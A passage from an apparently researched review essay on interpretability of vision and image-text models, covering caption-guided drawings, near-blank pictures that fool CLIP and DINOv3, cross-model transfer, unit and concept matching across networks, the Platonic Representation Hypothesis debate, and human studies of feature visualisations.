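To guard against patterns that scored well in only one view, Tian and Ha also averaged the score over random crops and filled the uncovered parts of the canvas with random noise, so that the score couldn't depend on a particular background. After 2,000 steps, the prompt "Human" had produced a rough human shape and "Walt Disney Land" a castle.

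The researchers also ran a gradient search on 200 triangles with the same captions. The evolved pictures had clearer boundaries between shapes, but the researchers thought both sets fitted the captions. Repeating the evolutionary search from other random starts gave very different pictures for the same caption. CLIP was the same in all these runs, so much of a picture's appearance comes from the search and the starting point. A single triangle picture of Tokyo is therefore weak evidence about how CLIP represents Tokyo. More triangles didn't always help, as the 200-triangle version of "A picture of Tokyo" came out poorly.

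The paper describes its pictures as "aligned with human interpretation of language", but its only evidence is the examples it shows. No one outside the project named the pictures or matched them to captions.

### Nearly blank pictures that match a caption

Researchers have also continued to invert image-text models by optimizing pixels directly. Kazemi and colleagues produced readable pictures by combining random distortions with penalties for large pixel values and for large differences between neighboring pixels. They started at 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged the picture twice. Their examples were better with CLIP models trained on 400 million image-caption pairs than with models trained on 12 or 15 million, though the datasets differed in more than size.

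Fort and Whitaker got coherent pictures by adjusting layers at many resolutions. They averaged the gradients of three CLIP models but say that this improved the pictures only marginally and that one model is enough. White, by contrast, relied on several networks. A search that favours large shapes may have less need of an ensemble to produce readable pictures. They didn't test whether it also has less need of one to produce pictures that transfer. They also found that some CLIP models gave particularly poor pictures, for no reason they could identify.

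Adversarially training the model also improves the drawings. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that searching for a picture to match a caption gave mainly noise with ordinary CLIP models, but clearly recognisable features with adversarially trained versions. Ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers differ in the same way.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) produced the most extreme unreadable pictures in *SPOOK*, using a search adapted from the earlier SPOOF experiments. They again allowed 50,000 tries per target, but started with a white canvas and scored each picture by its similarity to the target. They then checked whether the intended target scored higher than 999 others. They also tested DINOv3, a self-supervised model trained without captions, using the average code of 50 photographs of a class as the target.

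| Model and target | Blank canvas | Edited canvas | Real photographs | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, "a photo of a" and an ImageNet label | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 94.1% |
| CLIP, captions of photographs from Flickr | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 87.6% |
| DINOv3, average code of a class | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 85.8% |

The middle columns give average similarities. For the ImageNet captions, the edited canvases differed from plain white in about 440 of their 150,528 colour values and looked like white paper with a few coloured dots. CLIP still gave them higher similarity scores with the caption than it gave real photographs.

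The DINOv3 result shows that the modality gap can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained without captions has no such gap. The gap may still help explain why the dots scored so much higher than photographs with CLIP, while with DINOv3 they scored slightly lower on average.

Gupta and colleagues also blended each edited canvas with a real photograph of the target. The score often dropped sharply partway through the blend and recovered only near the pure photograph. It should have stayed high if the dots were a faint version of what the photograph contains, so the two pictures seem to reach the same score in different ways.

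### Tests on a second model

The dotted canvases hardly transfer to other models. Other models, including others in the CLIP family, ranked the intended target first about 1% of the time or less. Guessing among 1,000 targets would be right 0.1% of the time, so the models may still respond to the canvases slightly alike. But the canvases transfer far less well than evolved images did between AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

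This result applies only to pictures from a search with one model, one fixed view and no ensemble, so other pictures made with CLIP may still transfer. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports alterations, found by searching with many CLIP models, that carry over to models outside the search. This fits the earlier evidence that ensembles remove what is specific to one network.

Kazemi and colleagues come closer to testing whether readable pictures transfer between models. They used one CLIP model to make 100 pictures from the caption "A successful student in university", then used another CLIP model to sort them into "man" and "woman". The second model classified 98 of them as "man". When the caption specified the student's sex, the second model's label matched it almost every time. The same happened with nurses, mechanics and other occupations.

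So something in these pictures that indicates a man or a woman carries over from one CLIP model to another. But the second model had only two answers to choose from, which makes the test closer to White's four-label survey than to a ranking among 1,000 captions. The researchers wanted to measure gender bias, not transfer, and they didn't test whether the second model could tell a student from a nurse.

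Demanding transfer tests have therefore been run almost entirely on pictures that people can't recognise, while recognisable pictures have had an easy test or none. CLIPDraw could fill this gap with little effort. Someone could make drawings for 1,000 captions without choosing among the results, then have image-text models with other designs and training data rank the captions for each drawing. Penalising lettering during the search would stop the models from using words written in a drawing to identify its caption.

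### Fifty concepts from SigLIP

White has moved from working with labels to working with concepts inside an image-text model. In an interview with Elliott (2025), in *Reprogramming Sensory Habits*, he describes *Atlas of Perception*, a sculpture with screens arranged like flower petals. The screens show animated pictures of about fifty concepts from SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP. Each concept is a pattern of activity inside the model that interpretability researchers can separate from the rest, and nobody decides beforehand what it should stand for. White nicknamed each one after seeing the pictures, to avoid names like "Concept 1182".

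He included only pictures he calls "self-activating", meaning he had verified that they activate the SigLIP concept they represent. This is a sensible rule for an artwork, because an artist who adjusts a picture for its looks or animates it could easily lose what the model was responding to, and the check would catch that.

The check doesn't test transfer, because SigLIP both supplied the concept and judged the picture. Every fooling image in the 2014 experiments would pass a check of this kind, and so would the dotted canvases if they were judged by the model that guided them. Freiberger and colleagues found that fooling images also work on a model of SigLIP's type. White gave photographs of the tick print to seven held-out networks, any of which could have disagreed, but no other network judged the picture made with SigLIP.

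A transfer test would also be harder to set up for a concept than for a label. Other networks trained on ImageNet have an output for "tick", but another image-text model has no Concept 1182, so somebody would first have to find the nearest counterpart, if there is one. Testing people is awkward for a similar reason: White's nicknames record what he saw in the pictures, and there is no independent right answer to compare them with.

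White compares the concepts to the primary colours, and suggests that a fixed set of "primary visual concepts" might account for everything in a visual scene. Red, green and blue can be mixed to match so many colours because most people's eyes have the same three types of colour sensor. The comparison would hold for SigLIP's concepts only if other models, or people, broke pictures down in much the same way, and fifty concepts chosen from one model aren't enough to show that they do.

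### Sketches that people made

In *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) instead gave models sketches drawn by people. They showed 5,563 people photographs of objects from 128 categories, such as "lion" and "banjo", and gave them 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw something recognisable. This produced about 90,000 sketches, mostly drawn with a mouse or trackpad.

In a separate task, 1,709 people labelled a sample of 8,192 sketches. Of these, 579 had also drawn for the study, but nobody saw their own sketches. They typed their guesses and could use any of 1,854 object names, which is much closer to free naming than the forced choices in the tests of fooling images. The intended name made up 3% of the answers for the four-second sketches and 20% for the 32-second ones, though counting second and later guesses lowers these shares. Many of the wrong answers were related in meaning to the intended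 name. White's twelve students, who chose from four words, got everything right, and the difference gives some idea of how much a short list can help.

The researchers then tested 17 vision models, including CLIP. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on sketches to name them from the model's activations, choosing only among the 128 categories in the set. Their results are compatible with Fernando and colleagues' earlier report that ImageNet classifiers give people's quick sketches low confidences, because a network's activations can contain enough information to identify a sketch even if its original outputs don't reflect it.

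Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether the same kinds of sketch were hard for people and models, rather than comparing their accuracy directly, because the two groups had different lists. To some degree they were, and models with a pattern of successes closer to people's also tended to have uncertainty closer to people's. CLIP was among the most accurate and most human-like models. But even the best models matched people much less closely than people matched one another.

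The study also has the best evidence here that people can recognise drawings made with CLIP's help. It used CLIPasso, a program that adjusts a small number of strokes until CLIP's activations for the drawing are close to its activations for a photograph. The researchers made 8,192 drawings with 4, 8, 16 or 32 strokes, one for each sketch in their sample, without selecting them for quality. Then 1,481 people labelled the drawings using the same procedure.

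People recognised CLIPasso's drawings about as well as human sketches of the same objects at the corresponding level of detail, though they rarely gave the intended name for either. They also gave much the same range of answers for the most detailed CLIPasso drawings as for the human ones. With fewer strokes, the answers diverged, which suggests that sparse CLIPasso drawings and sparse human sketches preserve different information about the object.

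CLIPasso works from a photograph, which shows the object's position and outline. CLIPDraw and the triangle search have to find a shape from the caption alone, so people might recognise their drawings less often than CLIPasso's.

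## Whether agreement on a drawing means shared internal features

When several separately trained networks give an ink drawing the same label, it is tempting to conclude that they have learned the same features. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Networks that had no part in making a drawing give it the intended label.
2. The drawing is unlike the photographs the networks learned from, so they can't just be repeating what they saw in training.
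3. They must therefore be responding to the same property of the drawing.
4. If they respond to the same property, they have learned the same feature.

The claim about labels is true of the tick print, which seven held-out networks recognised. The claim about photographs matters because agreement on ordinary photographs is unsurprising. Two networks that each label 90% of a set of photographs correctly must agree on at least 80% of it, however differently they work. Nothing guarantees such agreement on a drawing in flat ink on plain paper. But a drawing only has to resemble the photographs in whatever each network measures, which might differ between networks.

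### A striped disc

Suppose two networks learned the label "target" from photographs in which every target is both striped and round, and everything else is neither. Network A's logit for "target" is 3 if the picture has stripes and 0 otherwise. Network B's is 3 if the object is round and 0 otherwise. The logit for "other" is always 0 in both. The two networks give identical scores to every training photograph.

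| Picture | Confidence, network A | Confidence, network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped disc | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Striped square | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Plain disc | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Plain square | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both networks label the striped disc a target with 95% confidence, although they share no features. The same label therefore doesn't imply that they responded to the same property. Only a picture that separates the two properties, such as the striped square, shows the difference.

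Networks can also disagree on a drawing even though they share internal features. Two networks could both measure stripes and roundness in their middle layers and differ only in the last layer, where the first multiplies stripes by 3 and roundness by 0, and the second multiplies stripes by 0 and roundness by 3. They would behave exactly like A and B, but their middle layers would have identical features.

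A shared property also doesn't guarantee a shared feature. One network might detect a disc by its constant curvature and another by its lack of corners, so they would agree about discs and squares but not about ovals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a general form of this difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a detector responds to discs and ovals alike, its responses to discs can't settle whether it represents "disc" or "disc or oval". The paper also argues that finding similar structures inside two models isn't enough to settle what those structures represent.

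### Composites and held-out networks

Network A scores the striped disc and the striped square equally, at 0.95, so a search guided by A alone favors neither. A search guided by the average of A and B favors the disc, which averages 0.95, over the square, which averages 0.73. An ensemble therefore reduces the effect of one network's quirks, but it can also favor a composite, meaning a drawing that contains a separate feature for each member. The limit on strokes probably makes composites less likely, because drawing one feature that raises the scores of six networks takes fewer strokes than drawing six features that each raise the score of one.

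Held-out networks help to detect composites. A third network that responds only to the colour orange would give a black-and-white striped disc a confidence of 0.50. How much evidence its result adds depends on how many different properties networks might rely on.

Suppose every network relies on one property picked at random from a list, and the search produces a drawing with every property that the six ensemble members use. If the list has ten properties, the chance that seven held-out networks all recognise the drawing is about 0.8%. If it has only three, the chance is about 76%, even though any two networks rely on the same property just a third of the time. On these assumptions, the tick print is good evidence that networks don't each use something different, but much weaker evidence that they all use the same thing. White's selection of the print weakens both conclusions, because even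 with ten properties, about one in 120 drawings would be recognised by all seven held-out networks.

Shared training data makes a short list of useful properties more likely. Networks trained on the same photographs are helped only by properties that predict the labels in those photographs, so in the made-up example every successful network must use stripes, roundness or a mixture of the two. Agreement may then reflect the photographs more than the networks. This concern is weaker for the eye drawing, because White's networks and Google's service probably learned from different photographs, but that is a single case.

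The list of labels also matters, because a network can label a drawing "tick" just because the drawing is even less like everything else on the list. One network might give "crab" a low score because the drawing has no claws, and another because it has the wrong colour.

The relabelling experiment shows that networks of different designs can learn some of the same patterns from the same photographs. Shared features are therefore a reasonable explanation for a drawing that transfers, but the drawing could also be a composite, with different strokes mattering to different networks. Researchers could test this by covering one group of strokes at a time. If covering one group lowered the score on all thirteen networks in the tick test, a common feature would be likely. If different groups mattered to different networks, the drawing would be a composite. White's 2019 paper doesn't report such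 a test.

### Matching units between networks

Anyone with access to the networks' weights can also compare their units directly. Yosinski and Clune, who had worked on the fooling images, did this with Li and other colleagues in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs, starting each from different random weights. All four got between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation photographs right.

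The researchers ran the validation photographs through the networks and recorded every unit's activations. For each unit in one network, they found the unit on the same layer of another network whose activations had the highest correlation with its own. A correlation of 1 means that two units' activations rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Convolutional layer | Number of units | Units with no counterpart above 0.5 |
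|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 17% |
| Second | 256 | 37% |
| Third | 384 | 63% |
| Fourth | 384 | 92% |
| Fifth | 256 | 75% |

Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but most units in the later layers had none, even though this comparison is about as favourable to shared features as a comparison of separate networks can be. Matching units by mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, gave much the same matches in the two layers the researchers showed.

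Two other copies of AlexNet had still agreed on the label for most of the evolved images. The experiments aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that networks can often agree on an odd picture without all their units matching.

A unit with no match in another network doesn't always mean that the other network lacks the feature, because a network can spread one feature over several units. Suppose one network has separate units for stripes and roundness, and another has a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference. Both networks hold the same information. But if the two properties vary independently and by the same amount, no unit in the first network correlates with any unit in the second at more than 0.71, positively or negatively. A unit that adds up four such properties correlates with each of them at 0.5, which is the threshold in the table.

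Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. The predictions were fairly good with an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. So small groups of units in the two networks seem to carry similar information in these layers, but divide it up differently. In the last three layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The researchers couldn't tell whether the features were really different or the training of the prediction had failed.

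Two networks can also be compared by joining them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. The combination still worked well when one network had learned from ImageNet and the other from photographs of places. This suggests that networks share features across different training photographs as well as different starting weights. The early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that early units match best. However, a successful join shows only that one network's later layers can use the output of the other's early layers, and the added layer can partly rearrange that output first.

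### Fifty concepts in six networks

Comparing networks that differ in design and training is a stronger test. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues looked for matching units among eight models. Five analyse images: a ResNet-50 trained with labels, a version of CLIP, and three self-supervised networks. The other three generate images.

A generator doesn't take photographs as input, so the researchers had it make 1,600 pictures and ran those through the other networks. They compared both how strongly two units responded to each picture and where in the picture they responded. Two units counted as a match if each was among the five units most correlated with the other. The researchers then kept the generator's units that had a match in all five analysing networks and merged those that responded alike. This typically left about 50 concepts per set of pictures.

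These concepts included parts of objects, outlines and colours. For ImageNet's "tench", a kind of fish, they included a person's head, hand and shirt, presumably because the photographs often show an angler holding the fish. White's cello drawing had a shape where the cellist would be. Networks can therefore share a feature that predicts a label but isn't part of the object.

The researchers also used inversion to find out what a matched unit responds to. They searched the generator's codes for pictures in which one unit was active in the same places as its partner was in a given photograph, and repeated the search from several random codes. For one unit that responded to a red hat, the resulting pictures all contained red, but not all contained hats. This test separates color from object, as the striped square separates stripes from roundness.

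Another demonstration comes closer to White's drawings. Dravid and colleagues showed sketches and cartoons to an analysing network and searched for a generated picture in which the matched units responded the same way. The results looked more like photographs but kept the sketch's layout and pose, so at least some shared units respond sensibly to drawings. However, the paper shows examples without counting failures. Also, people had made the sketches to look like their subjects.

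About 50 concepts is a small number for networks with thousands of units each, although one concept can cover several units. The matching rule also sets no minimum correlation, so a unit's best match might still be a poor one. Dravid and colleagues note that their method can pick up spurious correlations too. In their example, a picture of a dog with its mouth closed, units in two different models were active where the tongue would usually be.

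The method failed on diffusion models, a newer type of generator. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since reported matched units between diffusion transformers and versions of CLIP at four sizes, and shows the images that activate those units most. Such matches therefore occur in newer generators too, but the images don't show what share of units have a match.

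### One dictionary for three models

More recently, researchers have looked for shared concepts that a network may spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list, or dictionary, of learned concepts. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a version with one list of 6,144 concepts for three models: DinoV2 (self-supervised), SigLIP, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels (ViT here).

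At each step of training, they picked one model at random, converted its final-layer activations into a short list of active concepts, and used that list to rebuild the activations of all three models for the same pictures. Training reduced the total error:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \left\lVert A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)} D^{(j)} \right\rVert$$

$A^{(j)}$ is the activations of model $j$, $Z^{(i)}$ is the concepts found in the chosen model $i$, and $D^{(j)}$ is the dictionary that turns those concepts back into model $j$'s activations. A concept found in SigLIP lowers the error most if it also helps predict the other two models' activations.

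The concepts partly carried over between models, since each model's activations could be partly rebuilt from those of the others. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three models, but not necessarily on the same parts of the same pictures, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often all three models activated a concept together. The concepts that contributed most to rebuilding the activations were the most widely shared. Roughly the top 100 were active in all three models together 50% to 80% of the time, compared with overall figures of 34% for SigLIP, 33% for ViT and 27% for DinoV2.

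Some concepts were specific to one model. A group active only in DinoV2 responded to perspective, such as lines running to a vanishing point. A few in SigLIP responded both to an object and to written text about it, which recalls the lettering in CLIPDraw's pictures.

The training encourages sharing, so the shared concepts are partly a result of the method. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most such methods implicitly assume that different models recover the same underlying factors. As a check, Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder on each model, with no pressure to share, and compared these dictionaries with the shared one. By a fairly lenient standard (a cosine similarity above 0.5), 38% of the shared concepts had a counterpart in ViT's own dictionary, 26% in DinoV2's and 23% in SigLIP's. None had a counterpart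 in a random dictionary. The researchers suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. Some of the concepts may also be compromises that suit no single model especially well.

All the matching methods so far depend on photographs or on generated pictures that resemble them, so the striped disc is a problem for these methods too. In a collection where everything striped is also round, network A's stripe detector and network B's roundness detector have a correlation of 1. Li and colleagues' method would match the two units, and a shared dictionary could store them as one concept, even though their correlation is 0 on the four pictures in the table.

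Thasarathan and colleagues used inversion to compare a concept across models, making an image for each model that activated the concept as strongly as possible. If a concept combined stripes in model A with roundness in model B, A's image should be full of stripes and B's full of discs. Their published examples mostly look alike across the three models, with curves, crosses or keypads in all three images. But DinoV2's simpler patterns were much larger than the others', and for a concept that seemed to represent brown grass, some models' images also contained birds. The researchers judged the likeness by eye. When making the images, they used a penalty that favours natural-looking results, which may have hidden some differences.

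### Which pictures a network places close together

It is also possible to compare networks without matching any units, by asking which pictures each one treats as similar. Two pictures with similar activations are close neighbours. Huh and colleagues scored the agreement between networks $A$ and $B$ as the average share of neighbours they have in common:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

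where $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ pictures closest to picture $i$ in network $A$. If two networks each list ten neighbours for a photograph and four appear on both lists, that photograph scores 0.4.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and goal. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another than weaker models did. The paper suggests that each additional task rules out some ways of representing pictures, so fewer are left for models that can do many tasks. It also proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea it names after Plato's ideal world behind appearances.

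The evidence for that larger claim comes mostly from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models. The agreement was still low, at no more than 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A score of 0.16 means that, on average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap from perfect agreement is noise or a real difference. They also list reasons why models might not converge, or might converge for reasons unrelated to reality, such as researchers' shared habits and hardware.

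Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the reported trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. Larger models have longer lists of activations, and some measures give longer lists higher scores even when the models are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so even if every score were due to chance, the best one would usually be higher for the larger models.

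Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects in 204 pairs of vision and language models by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the whole calculation many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. This lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure that uses all the distances between pictures at once, but left it near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which pictures they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

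The dispute has continued. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting the best score over many layers can remove a real trend, so convergence in the overall arrangement remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale, because one compares rankings by closeness and the other compares distances. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models become aligned but finds no good reason to describe this as convergence on an underlying reality.

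Most of this argument is about pictures and captions. The result most relevant to image classifiers is Huh and colleagues' result for the 78 vision models. It probably stands, because it used shared neighbours, the measure that the correction hardly changed.

Similar designs could explain part of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure with random weights, before any training, and 0.612 afterwards. In that test, much of the similarity came from the models' common design rather than from anything they had learned. The result may not carry over to vision models of different types, and Gröger and colleagues' work gives reason to be careful with uncorrected scores. But it shows why an untrained network is a useful comparison. For White's drawings, the equivalent would be to check how much networks of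 very different designs still agree.

Agreement about neighbours is also weak evidence about which features produce it. If the more striped objects in a set of photographs are always rounder, network A could order the photographs by stripes and network B by roundness, and the two orders would be the same. Agreement on photographs does not guarantee agreement on other images either, as the cross-model tests of metamers showed.

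### Explaining a unit to people

Even if a drawing contains a feature that many networks share, a viewer still has to work out which feature it is. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how well people can do this with synthetic images made for single filters inside a network.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) made images that maximised the average response of a GoogLeNet filter across the whole picture. In each trial, a participant saw some images that activated a filter strongly and some that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. These example images were either synthetic or photographs from ImageNet.

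| Images shown as a guide | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |
| One strongly activating synthetic image | 65% |
| One strongly activating photograph | 73% |

People who saw no guide images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. People who saw photographs were also quicker and more confident. The first two rows come from ten participants and the last two from a second experiment with 23. Experts did no better than beginners. Results were only slightly better for filters chosen because their synthetic images seemed easy to interpret than for random ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

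The task may favour photographs over synthetic images, because the two pictures to choose from were also photographs. If network A had a stripe detector and everything striped was round, nine photographs of striped round objects would let a person pick another striped round object without knowing which property mattered. A synthetic image with stripes and no disc would identify the cause better, but knowing the cause would not improve the person's score. The researchers also chose photographs that produced extremely high or low responses, which made the task easier than usual.

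*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested more directly whether people understood what causes a unit to activate. Participants had to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 60% of the time with no images. The synthetic images therefore helped only modestly, and simpler kinds of image helped about as much.

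These experiments concern units in the middle of a network and images made with gradients and penalties. White's drawings target whole labels and use a few strokes, which might make the cause easier to see or leave several causes mixed together. Synthetic images can also misrepresent how a network behaves on ordinary photographs, as *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) warns.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) ran similar experiments on several vision models and found that individual units were no easier for people to interpret in models that were larger, trained on more data, designed differently or trained with a different method. Even if stronger vision models come to represent pictures in more similar ways, their individual units may remain just as hard to interpret.
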